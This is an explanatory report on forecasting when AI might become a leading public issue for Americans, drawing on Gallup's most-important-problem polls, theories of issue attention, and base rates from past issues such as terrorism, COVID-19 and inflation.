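# How to Detect a Coming Shift in Mass Concern about AI

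## What mass concern is and how issues rise and fall

Mass concern about an issue means that people across a country both worry about it and rank it high among the country's problems. In 2026 Americans worry about artificial intelligence (AI) but don't rank it high. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. But in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which tracks what Americans name as the country's biggest problem, only 1% named computers or technology in September 2026, the closest category to AI that Gallup reports. In a poll from just before the November midterm elections, described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), the economy and living costs also came well ahead of AI.

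Both kinds of figure can be right because they measure different things. An analyst who wants to foresee AI becoming a leading public issue has to distinguish between them, and needs some idea of how other issues have risen and faded.

### Worry, salience and attention

*Worry* is the share of people who say AI is harmful, risky or moving too fast when a survey asks them about it. *Salience* is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues. *Attention* is what people look up, read and talk about, whether or not it worries them.

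A homeowner with an old roof has said for years that it bothers her, but when asked to name the household's biggest problem, she says the mortgage. If she pays off the mortgage, she may name the roof instead, although it leaks no more than before and she worries about it no more. Only its salience has risen. If a television series on thatching gets her reading about roofs for a week, only her attention has risen. If a surveyor tells her that the beams are rotting in the same month that she loses her job, she worries more about the roof, but it stays well down her list of problems. She may not look anything up either, because the surveyor has already told her what she needs to know.

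Whole countries behave this way too. In the trend tables that Gallup (2026) published with its July survey, the share of Americans who called economic conditions poor jumped from 11% in early March 2020 to 39% in the first half of April, as the pandemic closed businesses. But the economy did not become more salient. The share who named an economic problem as the country's most important was 13% in both months, presumably because many people named the virus instead.

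This kind of competition is built into the question. Mueller (1996), writing about how little Americans think about foreign affairs, called it "something of a contest" in which people must pick one irritant from all the calamities in the news. They may give more than one answer, but most do not. In each of the first nine months of 2026, Gallup recorded between 133 and 140 answers for every 100 people interviewed. Because people give so few answers, AI can hardly climb far unless they stop naming something else.

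Worry about AI may also fail to turn into salience because many people expect the harm to fall on others. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a British survey from May 2023 in which 64% of adults expected robotics and AI to cause a net loss of jobs, but only 14% worried about their own current job. That survey is old by the standards of AI, and more people now worry that their own type of work will be automated. The share rose from 18% in 2019 to 28% in early 2025 in Britain, and from 23% in 2021 to 31% in early 2025 in the United States. The gap still matters because people listing one or two problems can more easily leave out a danger to the labour market in general than a danger to their own pay.

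### Indicators that lead, coincide and lag

A *leading* indicator of mass concern is a measure that moves before salience does. A *coincident* indicator moves at the same time as salience and a *lagging* indicator moves afterwards, so neither gives advance warning.

Research on other issues has found measures of each type, though some lead or follow something other than salience. *What We Read, What We Search* (2018), which compares news and search attention in 193 countries, cites work by Towers and colleagues on Ebola in the United States. They used a Granger causality test, which checks whether the past values of one series improve a forecast of another beyond what the other's own past values can do. News coverage improved forecasts of web searches in this way. For Ebola, then, news led attention, but the result does not show whether it also led salience.

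Companies' public statements are a coincident measure. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) identified 48 peaks in news coverage and 40 peaks in Google searches across nine social issues. Companies' statements jumped in the same month as the peak and tapered off afterwards. Someone tracking these statements would therefore learn of a surge in attention at about the same time as everyone else.

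Government reorganisation tends to coincide with public concern or lag behind it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) covers 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an agency or other unit, and compares them with answers to the "most important problem" question in 79 Gallup polls. In seven of twelve policy areas, agency activity peaked in the same decade as public concern. In four it peaked a decade later, and only in social welfare a decade earlier. The creation of entirely new agencies fits this pattern less well, because it came before public concern in economic policy, housing and welfare.

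Data recorded at long intervals can hide which of two series moved first. Two series that peak in the same decade may have peaked nine years apart, in either order. Monthly data have the same weakness on a smaller scale, since a measure that runs ten days ahead of public opinion will seem to move at the same time as opinion in a monthly poll.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay on the environmental movement, the American economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to many domestic problems passes through five stages. Peters and Hogwood point out that Downs relied on his own perception and gave no measurements, so the last column below lists signs an analyst could track at each stage.

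| Stage | What happens | What the data should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | The condition exists and specialists are alarmed, but the public takes little notice | Thin coverage, much of it local or specialist; flat searches; almost nobody names the issue as a top problem |
| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | A crisis alerts the public, and leaders promise to solve the problem | Coverage, searches and salience jump close together; pledges and bills multiply |
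| Realizing the cost of significant progress | People learn that a solution will take money and sacrifice | Coverage stays high but turns to cost and conflict; support for particular measures slips |
| Gradual decline of public interest | People grow discouraged or bored, and other issues compete | Salience and searches drift down over months; worry may hold up |
| Post-problem | The issue leaves the centre of attention, but new agencies and laws remain | Low salience with occasional spikes, from a higher floor than before |

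For the last stage the policy scholar Matthew Cahn quotes Downs's own phrase, "a twilight realm of lesser attention".

*Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species* (Reamer and Yeager, 2025) describes an issue that went through most of the sequence, the plight of the North Atlantic right whale. The whale drew little coverage until the summer of 2017, when at least a dozen died in Canadian waters and governments promised to act. By 2019 the stories were about a dispute between whale advocates and New England lobster fishers over rules on fishing gear. In December 2022 Congress blocked new rules on the lobster fishery for six years, and during 2023 journalists and readers lost interest, although ships and a changing climate still threatened the few hundred whales left.

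Reamer and Yeager compare this with the Rice's whale of the Gulf of Mexico, which scientists recognised as a separate species in 2021 and which numbers only about 50. They analysed 35 newspaper texts about it from 2021 to 2024 and judged that the issue had never left the pre-problem stage. The Rice's whale is the much rarer animal, so the seriousness of a problem evidently does not decide whether the cycle starts. Reamer and Yeager think the issue has qualities that could help it attract wide attention, and Downs's scheme supports little more than that kind of judgement in advance. The scheme implies a recognisable sequence once an issue has broken through, so someone who sees coverage turn from alarm to the cost of solving the problem can expect interest to fade. The breakthrough itself matters most for a forecast about AI, but the scheme implies only that some crisis will probably set it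 off.

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed that issues rise because attention attracts more attention, and fall because newspapers, parliaments and people can handle only so much at once. *Junk News Bubbles* (2020) put these two forces into a simple simulation, which produced waves of attention like those researchers have observed in real media. Strengthening the pull of whatever was already trending made the waves taller and steeper. Such a simulation can show that the two forces are enough to make attention rise and fall, but not that they caused a particular rise or fall. The nearly constant number of answers per person in Gallup's poll fits the idea that people can handle only so many issues at once.

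The main objection to Downs is that many issues skip stages, come back, or never fade. Some of the best evidence comes from Peters and Hogwood's test of his theory on government agencies. They found that almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and two-thirds of all the changes in environmental agencies fell in the 1970s. But in the five areas where they could compare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. (Education is an odd inclusion among the five, since their own table puts its peak in the 1970s, at the end of the data.) Downs had expected some of this, having written that problems get more attention after going through the cycle than before. An analyst should therefore not mistake a fall from a peak for a return to the earlier level.

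Public opinion on the environment, Downs's own example, is harder to reconcile with his account. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of polls and found that pollution had largely vanished from the lists of biggest problems, while support for environmental protection had lasted. Americans now also worry a lot about AI but rarely name it among the biggest problems, even though AI has not been through a peak. An analyst therefore cannot tell from this combination alone whether an issue is rising or falling.

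Other issues stay at the top for years. More than half of Americans named an economic problem in every Gallup reading from March 2008 to August 2013. Some issues return. *Risk, Stigma, Trustworthiness, and Citizen Participation* reports that newspapers covered dioxin contamination in Midland, Michigan, heavily in the early 1980s, lost interest, and returned to it when residents and officials began to discuss the cleanup. The pattern can also vary by country, as it did in South Korean and American coverage of the H1N1 flu pandemic, according to *COVID-19 Discourse on Twitter in Four Asian Countries*.

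Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit the majority, and are not exciting in themselves. A deep recession hurts too many people to fit, which would have been his answer to the case of the economy. AI may fit as long as most people think it threatens somebody else's job. If they came to feel the harm themselves, AI would no longer meet his conditions, and there would be less reason to expect concern to fade after a first peak.

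### Agenda-setting

Also in 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published a study of undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues those voters called important closely matched the issues the news covered most. McCombs and Shaw attributed this match to what they called *agenda-setting*, the influence of news coverage on which issues people think about, whether or not it changes their opinions. More coverage of AI should therefore raise its salience even if worry stays the same.

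A match between news coverage and public opinion does not show which came first. This matters to a forecaster because, if news leads opinion, a count of articles, which anyone can update daily, should rise before a monthly poll does. But editors may be following their readers, or an event may move both. When a factory closes, for example, reporters write about it and the workers independently tell their neighbours. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* similarly explains the timing of company statements as a response to the same events that produce news and searches.

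The match is also looser for the general public than for people who follow politics. *Who Leads?*, a study of issue attention on social media, compared the issues that news outlets covered with the issues that other groups discussed. The correlation, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.79 for supporters of either party, 0.74 for the attentive public and 0.55 for the general public. National polls survey the general public, so an analyst who uses news coverage to infer what Americans in general think about is relying on one of the weaker correlations. *Who Leads?* also warns that the correlations don't show who influenced whom. Settling that takes data on whether the coverage or the discussion changed first.

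### Punctuated equilibrium, focusing events and policy windows

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones took the term *punctuated equilibrium* from evolutionary biology to describe policy that barely changes for years and then suddenly changes a great deal. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* attributes both the stability and the sudden change to political institutions interacting with the limits of human decision-making. Governments cannot deal with every problem at once, so they leave most to specialised committees, agencies and interest groups, which make small adjustments out of public view. Pressure for larger change can build for a long time without effect. Then something draws in outsiders, top politicians take up the issue, the public hears about it in new terms, and each newcomer attracts others.

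Baumgartner and Jones were mainly explaining policy, but their work also implies a limit on forecasting opinion. An analyst may clearly see pressure building, for example in rising worry, and still have no good way to tell whether a sudden shift will come next month or in five years.

How much warning polls give of a rise in concern depends on the kind of issue. *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda in Public Opinion* (2018) followed monthly British polls on the most important issue from 1985 to 2016 and found two ways that issues reached first place. Terrorism rose suddenly after attacks, while the economy took about a year, going from middling importance at the end of 2007 to first place at the start of 2009. Gallup found the same climb in the United States, where the share of people naming an economic problem rose from 22% in October 2007 to 86% in February 2009. It had already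 reached 60% by September 8, 2008, a week before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, so most of the rise came before the event that people now remember as the start of the crisis. Anyone following the monthly polls would have had months of notice that concern about the economy was rising, but no notice before a terrorist attack.

Concern about AI could take either route. Job losses that people feel gradually, in their own town or trade, would resemble the economy in 2008, and polls might detect the early rise. A deadly accident or a large AI-assisted attack would resemble terrorism. Political scientists call a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem a *focusing event*. The right whale deaths of 2017 were a small example. Most disasters do not keep their cause on the national agenda for long, so even an analyst who foresaw the event would have to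 guess whether the issue would stay there.

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, John Kingdon, another political scientist, explained when governments act. He described three largely independent streams: problems that people have noticed, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, changes of government and the public mood. A *policy window* is the short period when the three come together and a large change can pass. The difference between an open window and mass concern matters to a forecaster because mass concern feeds only some of the streams. *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives the example of American immigration, which had the public's attention but had become so partisan that no proposal was likely to win support from both parties. A salient issue can therefore go years without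 a law. Government activity can also peak before public interest does. In the data that Peters and Hogwood collected, the federal government was busiest with welfare agencies in the 1960s, a decade before public interest in welfare peaked. A burst of AI legislation would therefore not by itself show that the public had come to see AI as a leading problem.

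## Choosing the survey question that will count as a shift

Suppose an analyst had predicted early in 2025 that AI would soon matter more to Americans as a public issue. A year later, whether her forecast looked right would have depended on which poll she checked. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research with survey data up to March 2026, reports that AI had gained more importance in a year than any other issue. But Gallup still found that almost nobody named AI as the country's most important problem.

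Analysts who choose a poll after the data come in can nearly always find one that proves them right, so they need to write down the question, the threshold and the period beforehand. Some forecasters already do this. *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold, was set up to settle on the average of Gallup's four latest readings at the end of 2025. Its rules also specified in advance what would happen if Gallup began to report AI separately.

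### Five ways of asking

Gallup asks an open-ended question and sorts the answers into categories such as "advancement of computers/technology". The news site Puck asks likely voters to pick the biggest and second-biggest issues from a list of 16 that includes AI (*June 2026 Omnibus Topline*, 2026; *July 2026 Omnibus Topline*, 2026). The magazine The Argument asked registered voters for their top two issues, and its data director discusses the answers in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Blue Rose ranks issues by importance. Several of these pollsters also ask about worry alone.

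| Type of question | Poll | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, most important problem | Gallup, monthly, January to July 2026 | Below 0.5% in every month except April, at 1% |
| Closed list, biggest and second-biggest issue | Puck, about 1,000 likely voters a month | June: 1% first choice, 4% first or second; July: 2% and 4% |
| Top two issues | Jain, 3,008 registered voters, May 29 to June 3, 2026 | 6% |
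| Ranking by importance | Blue Rose Research | 29th of 39 issues, with the largest rise in a year |
| Worry alone | Puck and Blue Rose Research | 43% in June and 39% in July expected more harm than help from AI; 57% said it was advancing too fast |

Prompting probably accounts for much of the gap between Gallup's figure and the 4% to 6% in the other two polls. Gallup's respondents have to think of AI unaided, while people reading a list only have to recognise it. Puck's poll also counted second choices, which supplied three of AI's four points in June.

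Another open-ended question also drew few mentions of AI. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) reports on a July survey in which voters named the one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Pew's chart shows every answer that at least 4% of voters gave. It includes government ethics, immigration, healthcare, foreign policy and Trump himself, but not AI.

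With a closed list, the pollster also decides which issues can appear. Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026) gives results for eight issues, down to energy policy at 1%, but AI is not one of them. Pollsters also change their lists. YouGov renamed several issues in its tracker, and in June 2025 it changed how it asked the question, so a jump across that date might reflect the new format.

Rankings are an even weaker measure of how many people prioritize an issue. AI went from eleventh to ninth in Puck's order between June and July because its first-choice share changed by one percentage point, while the share choosing it first or second didn't change. Blue Rose gives no figure for the size of AI's rise, and an issue near the bottom of a list of 39 can rise many places.

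Pollsters can also ask about each issue separately, so that issues don't compete with each other. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026) reports that economic problems led when Pew asked 5,103 adults in April 2026 how big a problem each of several things was. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that the economy again came first when Pew asked voters before the midterms how important various issues were to their vote. But people can call everything important. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) describes a Gallup pre-election poll in which Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues, and the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest.

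Worry alone would be the worst event to forecast, because so many people already express it. Most Americans already say AI is moving too fast. Answers also change with the wording of the question. In the Blue Rose deck, pessimists outnumbered optimists 39% to 18% when the question was about AI's long-term impact on society, but optimists led 44% to 41% when it was about AI's future development.

The Argument's poll suggests that even extreme worry about AI has little to do with whether voters consider it a top issue. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but didn't put AI in their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction (4% to 11%, allowing for rounding). Among all voters, 6% put AI in their top two.

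Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see effects in their own lives. He compares it with the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights. Voters opposed overturning it, but polls gave little idea of how badly Republicans would suffer until it happened. The "don't care" in his title is too strong, since someone who puts rent and healthcare first may still care about AI.

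### Wlezien's criticism

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien thinks the most important problem question is itself badly flawed. In Wlezien (2003), *On the Salience of Political Issues*, he argues that it mixes how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem it is at the moment. He treats a voter's view of an issue as a product:

*importance × problem = b × |S − Q|*

Here *b* is the weight the voter gives the issue, *S* is the policy or outcome she wants, and *Q* is the one she gets. Wlezien also allows for raising the gap between *S* and *Q* to a power, so that large gaps count for more. When Gallup polls her, she names the issue with the largest product.

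Suppose a respondent gives living costs a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.3, and spreads the rest over other issues. On a common scale, prices are 6 points from where she wants them and AI is 4 points away. Multiplying each weight by its gap gives 3.0 for living costs and 1.2 for AI, so she names living costs. She would name AI instead if it went badly enough to widen its gap to 11, which would raise its product to 3.3. She would also name AI if she came to care more about it and swapped the two weights, giving AI 2.0 and living costs 1.8. The same would happen if prices improved until their gap was only 2, since living costs would fall to 1.0 while AI stayed at 1.2.

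An issue that people care about deeply but are content with would score zero on Gallup's question. AI could therefore matter a great deal to people who like what it does for them without showing up in the results.

This is a serious fault for a scholar who wants to measure importance. It matters less for forecasting mass concern, which roughly means that the public cares about AI and thinks it is going badly. The last route in the example is a bigger problem for a forecaster, because the voter's answer changes although her view of AI does not.

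*Measuring issue salience in British elections* (Johns, 2010) found that during the 2005 election, people who were not particularly knowledgeable often named whatever was prominent in the campaign as the most important issue. They may have been naming what politicians were arguing about rather than what mattered most to them. A loud political fight over AI could raise Gallup's figure in the same way.

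### Crowding out

Each person gives Gallup so few answers that a growing problem can push others out, an effect called *crowding out*. Wlezien estimated its size from answers given between 1973 and 2000. He measured the state of the economy with an index of leading economic indicators, and the threat from abroad by Americans' dislike of Russia. Together these accounted for about 73% of the variation in economic answers and about 68% of the variation in answers that concerned neither the economy nor foreign affairs, the group AI would belong to.

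That 68% may well be too high. Wlezien had only 28 yearly observations, and because the survey last included its question about Russia in 1994, he reused that year's figure for every later year. Slow-moving series can match one another partly by chance over so short a period.

Gallup's 2026 readings partly fit his argument. The share naming war in the Middle East rose from below 0.5% in February to 8% in April, and the share naming the cost of living rose from 8% in February to 15% in May. Immigration fell from 20% to 8% between February and May, while the number of answers per person barely changed. But crowding out may not fully explain immigration's fall. Shepard reports that fewer Americans called illegal immigration a very big problem in April 2026 than at the start of Trump's second term, on a question where choosing one issue doesn't limit choosing another.

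Mentions of AI don't automatically rise when other problems ease, either. From May to July, the share of respondents naming any economic problem fell from 37% to 28%, and the share naming war in the Middle East fell from 5% to 3%. Immigration recovered to 12%, but AI stayed below 0.5%. An analyst should therefore expect falling inflation or the end of a war to make room for AI only if AI already ranks near the top of the list.

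### Coding leakage

Gallup assigns each answer to a category. If a man says AI is going to take his job, a coder could put his answer under "advancement of computers/technology" or "unemployment/jobs". Concern about AI that is coded outside the technology category is *coding leakage*. A mother's worry about chatbots might go under "children's needs", and a complaint about what data centres do to electricity bills might go under the cost of living.

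The published figures limit how much concern about AI Gallup could have counted under unemployment. From January to July, that category stood at 2%, 2%, 3%, 2%, 1%, 3% and 1%. If all of those people had been thinking of AI and Gallup had moved them to technology, the highest three-month average for technology would have been about 2.7%, from February to April, counting readings below 0.5% as zero. Most of them presumably meant ordinary unemployment, so the share who meant AI must be much smaller. Larger categories could include more people who meant AI. "Economy in general" alone ranged from 9% to 15%.

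Researchers can avoid broad categories by counting exact words, as WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* does. Its top answer, "inflation", reached only 6.1% to 7.5%, and it notes that Gallup's grouping can produce higher figures. Searching Gallup's raw answers for "AI" would find the man worried about his job, however the coder had categorized his answer, but would miss someone who said "robots".

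### The definition of the shift

The shift to forecast occurs when the share of Americans who name AI or technology in response to Gallup's "most important problem" question averages at least 3% over three months. Despite its faults, the question has two large advantages. George Gallup developed it in the 1930s, so an analyst can look up how other issues behaved over decades. It is also open-ended, so respondents can name AI even if no pollster thought to list it.

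Readings below 0.5% count as zero. If Gallup adds a category for AI, the analyst adds it to the technology figure without counting anyone twice. A shift requires three consecutive readings that total at least nine percentage points, such as 2%, 3% and 4%. A single reading of 9% between two zeros would also qualify, so a sudden shock could count as a shift even if concern soon faded.

Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In a sample of 1,200, like Gallup's in July, about a dozen people could meet a 1% threshold, so sampling error alone might produce a "shift". By the time AI reached 10%, everyone would already know about the shift. A 3% threshold requires about 36 people to name AI, which is at least six times its July share. That month, 3% would have put AI level with war in the Middle East and just behind healthcare, so reaching it would mean that a noticeable number of people name AI, though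 still far fewer than name the cost of living.

Forecasters on the site Metaculus expect AI to go well past this. In July 2026 the 96 people who had answered Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* put the figure for January 2028 at 11.7%. There is some reason to discount that forecast, because the estimate for the end of 2025 in Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* was 1.15%, and Gallup's reading in January 2026 was below 0.5%.

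### What the definition misses

Gallup asks about problems facing *this country today*. Many of the harms people fear from AI are global and still to come, and some people may expect governments to prevent them. In *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities* (2011), Yeager, Larson and colleagues found that this wording can hide a great deal of concern. In September 2009 they randomly assigned 906 Americans to one of four versions of the question and recorded the first problem each person named.

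| What the question asked for | Environment or global warming | Economy or unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 1% | 49% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 7% | 32% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 14% | 21% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody stops it | 25% | 10% |

They got much the same result by telephone two months later, when 2% of respondents named the environment on the traditional wording and 21% did on the last one. People also seemed to mean their answers, since 24% of those who wanted the government to put a lot of effort into future problems named the environment, compared with 11% of the rest.

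A pollster who asked the last version about once a quarter might find far more concern about AI than Gallup does, but a high figure wouldn't be a sign that the shift was near. People can apparently regard something as the world's most serious future problem for a very long time without naming it as today's. In 2026, some 17 years after those experiments, the environment still hadn't risen above 1% in any of Gallup's readings from January to July.

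The definition also misses people who act on a dislike of AI without ranking it highly as a national issue. Angry residents could fill a council meeting, for example, without raising Gallup's figure. In Puck's June poll, 62% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, while 1% called AI the country's biggest issue.

The best second measure is the share of likely voters who choose AI first or second on Puck's list of issues, which was 4% in both June and July. The list names AI, so nobody has to code the answer, and respondents still have to choose between AI and other issues. If that share climbed to 10% while Gallup's technology category stayed flat, the analyst should suspect that Gallup is coding AI answers under other categories, or that people express the concern only when prompted. If only Gallup's figure rose, she should check for a change in its coding or a run of odd samples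 before announcing a shift. Puck polls likely voters rather than all adults and could drop AI from the list at any time, so its figure can support a judgement about the shift but can't replace the definition.

### Comparable series abroad

In Britain the nearest equivalent is the Ipsos Issues Index, a monthly survey in which people name the most important issues facing the country without seeing a list. It asks about *issues* where Gallup asks about *problems*, but the difference seems to matter little. *Distinguishing Between Most Important Problems and Issues* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) compared the two wordings in British data and found the answers "strikingly similar".

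The 3% threshold does not apply to the Ipsos index, however. Ipsos asks for the most important issue and then for any others, and its headline figure combines the answers, so an issue can reach 3% more easily than in Gallup's poll. An analyst following Britain should set a threshold from the index's history and use it throughout. Economic issues also dominate when Gallup asks people around the world about their own country's most important problem, so AI probably faces similar competition outside the United States.

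## How quickly other issues became top concerns

An analyst should first estimate how often obscure issues become prominent. This *base rate* gives her a starting probability, which she can then raise or lower based on the signals. If she starts with the news about AI instead, she will find something alarming in most weeks, and each item will look like the start of a shift.

The base rate has to describe the same event as the forecast, which here is a three-month average of at least 3% on Gallup's question. So she takes the issues that almost nobody names and counts how many reach that average within six months.

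### A count from early 2026

A hand count of Gallup's published monthly figures for January to July 2026 shows that 25 categories stood at 1% or less in January, including technology, terrorism, guns, Social Security and war in the Middle East. Two of the 25 had made the shift by July.

| Category | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Highest three-month average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
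| War in the Middle East | 1% | <0.5% | 5% | 8% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 6.0% |
| Fuel and oil prices | <0.5% | <0.5% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 3.7% |
| Education | <0.5% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |
| Technology | <0.5% | <0.5% | <0.5% | 1% | <0.5% | <0.5% | <0.5% | 0.3% |

The war reached the threshold in April and fuel in May. Education came closest among the other 23.

Two out of 25 is 8% per category per half-year. If technology had the same chance in every half-year, the probability of a shift within one year would be 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, and within three years 1 − 0.92⁶, or about 39%.

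Even if the 25 categories had moved independently, two rises would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 26%. But they were not independent. The United States and Israel struck Iran on February 28, after Gallup had finished its February interviews. Mentions of the war jumped in March, and mentions of fuel followed, presumably because the war raised fuel prices. Two rises with a single cause provide less evidence about the true rate than two independent rises would.

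So the 8% is based on one event in one half-year, and that half-year may have been unusual. If a shock of this size came every six months, 8% would be about right. If it came in one half-year out of four and nothing rose in the other three, the long-run rate would be 2%.

Moving the starting month shows that the result depends heavily on whether the period counted includes the shock. The counts below apply the same rule to Gallup's tables, including a 2001 table from *Terrorism Reaches Status of Korean and Vietnam Wars as Most Important Problem*, which Gillespie published two months after the September 11 attacks.

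| Six months counted | Categories at 1% or less at the start | Reached a 3% average | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 34 | 2 | 6% |
| January to July 2026 | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| February to August 2026 | 32 | 3 | 9% |
| March to September 2026 | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| May to November 2001 | 26 | 4 | 15% |

The third rise in the February count was in a separate category for war in general, and it was also due to Iran. By March the war had already lifted fuel and both war categories above 1%, so none of the three was eligible, and no other category rose.

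The 2001 figure is too high to use as a typical rate, because the only reason to pick that half-year is the attacks. They caused three of its four rises (terrorism, fear of war and national security). The fourth was immigration, which crossed the line with readings of 3%, 2% and 5% between July and early September. Technology could also cross the line with no obvious cause and few people noticing.

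Terrorism also exposes a weakness in the method. Nobody mentioned it in any of the five polls from May to early September 2001, and it is in the table only because Gillespie drew up the table afterwards. Someone making the table in May would probably have left out terrorism, even though it was about to rise more than any other issue.

A sensible starting value for AI is therefore 8% per half-year, but the analyst should repeat any later calculation with 2% and 15%. If her conclusion changes, it depends more on the starting value than on her signals. Many people already worry about AI, and it is better to account for this through the signals alone, since also raising the starting value may count the same worry twice. Gallup's results are another reason not to start higher. Gallup already had a category for computers and technology in 2001, and technology stayed at 1% or less in every month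 from October 2025 to September 2026.

### Jumps that fade

In Gallup's polls, the share of people naming immigration as a top concern was 19% in December 2025, 10% in January 2026 and 20% in February. Comparing only January and February would have made a return to a recent level look like a surge. By May the share had fallen to 8%. The three-month average was much steadier, at 16% for December to February and 15% for February to April, before dropping to 11% for March to May.

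Police brutality is a closer precedent for AI than immigration is, because immigration started from a high level. Police brutality was below 0.5% in Gallup's October 2025 poll, reached 3% in December, and was below 0.5% again by February. Its three-month average never exceeded 2%. If technology reached 3% in a single month, newspapers might well report that AI had become a public issue, but an analyst would need two more readings before confirming this.

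### Rises that followed an event

Earlier cases give a better idea of how quickly an issue can become a top concern than a single half-year can. Of the five cases in the table, the first three followed an event, and the last two grew out of conditions people lived with.

| Issue | Before | After | Time taken | Visible warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | <0.5%, September 7–10, 2001 | 46%, October 11–14, 2001 | 5 weeks | None in the polls |
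| COVID-19 | 13%, March 2020 | 45%, April 2020 | 1 month | Outbreaks abroad since January |
| Russia and Ukraine | <0.5%, January 2022 | 9%, March 2022 | 2 months | Russian troops on the border; 2% in February |
| Inflation | 2% or less until September 2021 | 17%, March 2022 | 6 months | Rising prices; growing gloom about the economy |
| Pollution (closed list, three choices) | 17%, 1965 | 53%, April 1970 | 5 years | Early laws; rising poll figures in 1969 |

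Polls gave no warning of the rises in concern about terrorism and COVID-19. The 13% that Gallup recorded for COVID-19 in March 2020 was enough on its own to meet the definition of a shift, since 13% and two zeros average 4.3%, so an analyst who relied on the survey would have learned of the shift only after it had happened. Following the hospitals of Wuhan and then northern Italy would have given several weeks' notice.

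A scheduled event is easier to foresee. In July 2022, the month after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, Gallup found that 8% of Americans named abortion as the country's most important problem, the highest share since tracking began in 1984. Another 6% named the courts. The press had published a draft of the ruling in May, so an analyst had nearly two months to prepare a forecast, but little basis for predicting whether the figure would be 4% or 20%.

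How long such concern lasts depends mostly on how long the danger lasts. Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010) traces mentions of terrorism from their 46% peak to 19% after one year, 11% after five and 1% after nine. They briefly returned to 8% after a man tried to blow up an airliner at Christmas 2009, and reached 16% in December 2015 after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino. Gallup's Rebecca Riffkin noted that mentions of terrorism had usually fallen quickly after a major incident (Washington Times, 2015). Concern about COVID-19 rose and fell with the disease. Mentions fell to 20% by early June 2020 and were back at 30% in July, according to Gallup. They dropped to 8% in June 2021, returned to 20% the following January, and were down to 3% two months later.

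A large shock also crowds out other issues. Between early September and mid-October 2001, the share of people naming education fell from 11% to 3% in Gillespie's table, and the share naming any economic problem fell from 39% to 20%. People also gave fewer answers, 108 for every 100 respondents compared with 125 before the September 11 attacks. An unrelated war or epidemic could therefore delay a shift on AI for months, even if the signals for AI were all rising.

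### Rises that people felt coming

Inflation is the best modern example of an issue that became a top concern through daily experience. Gallup's *How Do Americans View Higher Inflation?* reports that an average of only 1% of people named it in Gallup's question between 1990 and 2021. Gallup's *Inflation Dominates Americans' Economic Concerns in March* (2022) puts the share at no more than 2% until October 2021, when it reached 5%, followed by 7% in November, 8% in January, 10% in February and 17% in March.

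Warning signs appeared before public concern about inflation rose. The official inflation rate had reached 5% by May 2021, about five months before 5% of Americans named inflation as a top concern. In Gallup's monthly polling, the share of Americans who said the economy was getting worse also rose from 46% in April 2021 to 63% in September, while mentions of inflation were still at 2% or below.

Price data are a more trustworthy signal than pessimism about the economy. In January 2021, 66% of Americans already said the economy was getting worse, more than in September, but mentions of inflation didn't rise for most of a year. People can be pessimistic about the economy for many reasons, including a pandemic, so an increase in pessimism may suggest that an economic issue is coming, but it gives little idea of which one.

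YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation has been the most important issue in its polling for four years, and that concern about it reached a new high in October 2026. People see prices every time they shop, so they notice inflation even without news coverage.

But concerns that people feel directly can also vanish quickly. In May 2001, during California's power shortages, 12% of Americans named energy supplies as the most important problem and another 9% named fuel prices. By early September, before the September 11 attacks, both were at 1%. Concern about fuel prices has risen and fallen repeatedly since. It reached 22% in May 2006 and 25% in June 2008, yet no more than 1% of Americans named fuel or energy prices in 2021. Concern about inflation may have lasted since 2021 more because prices never went back down than because of the kind of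 issue it is.

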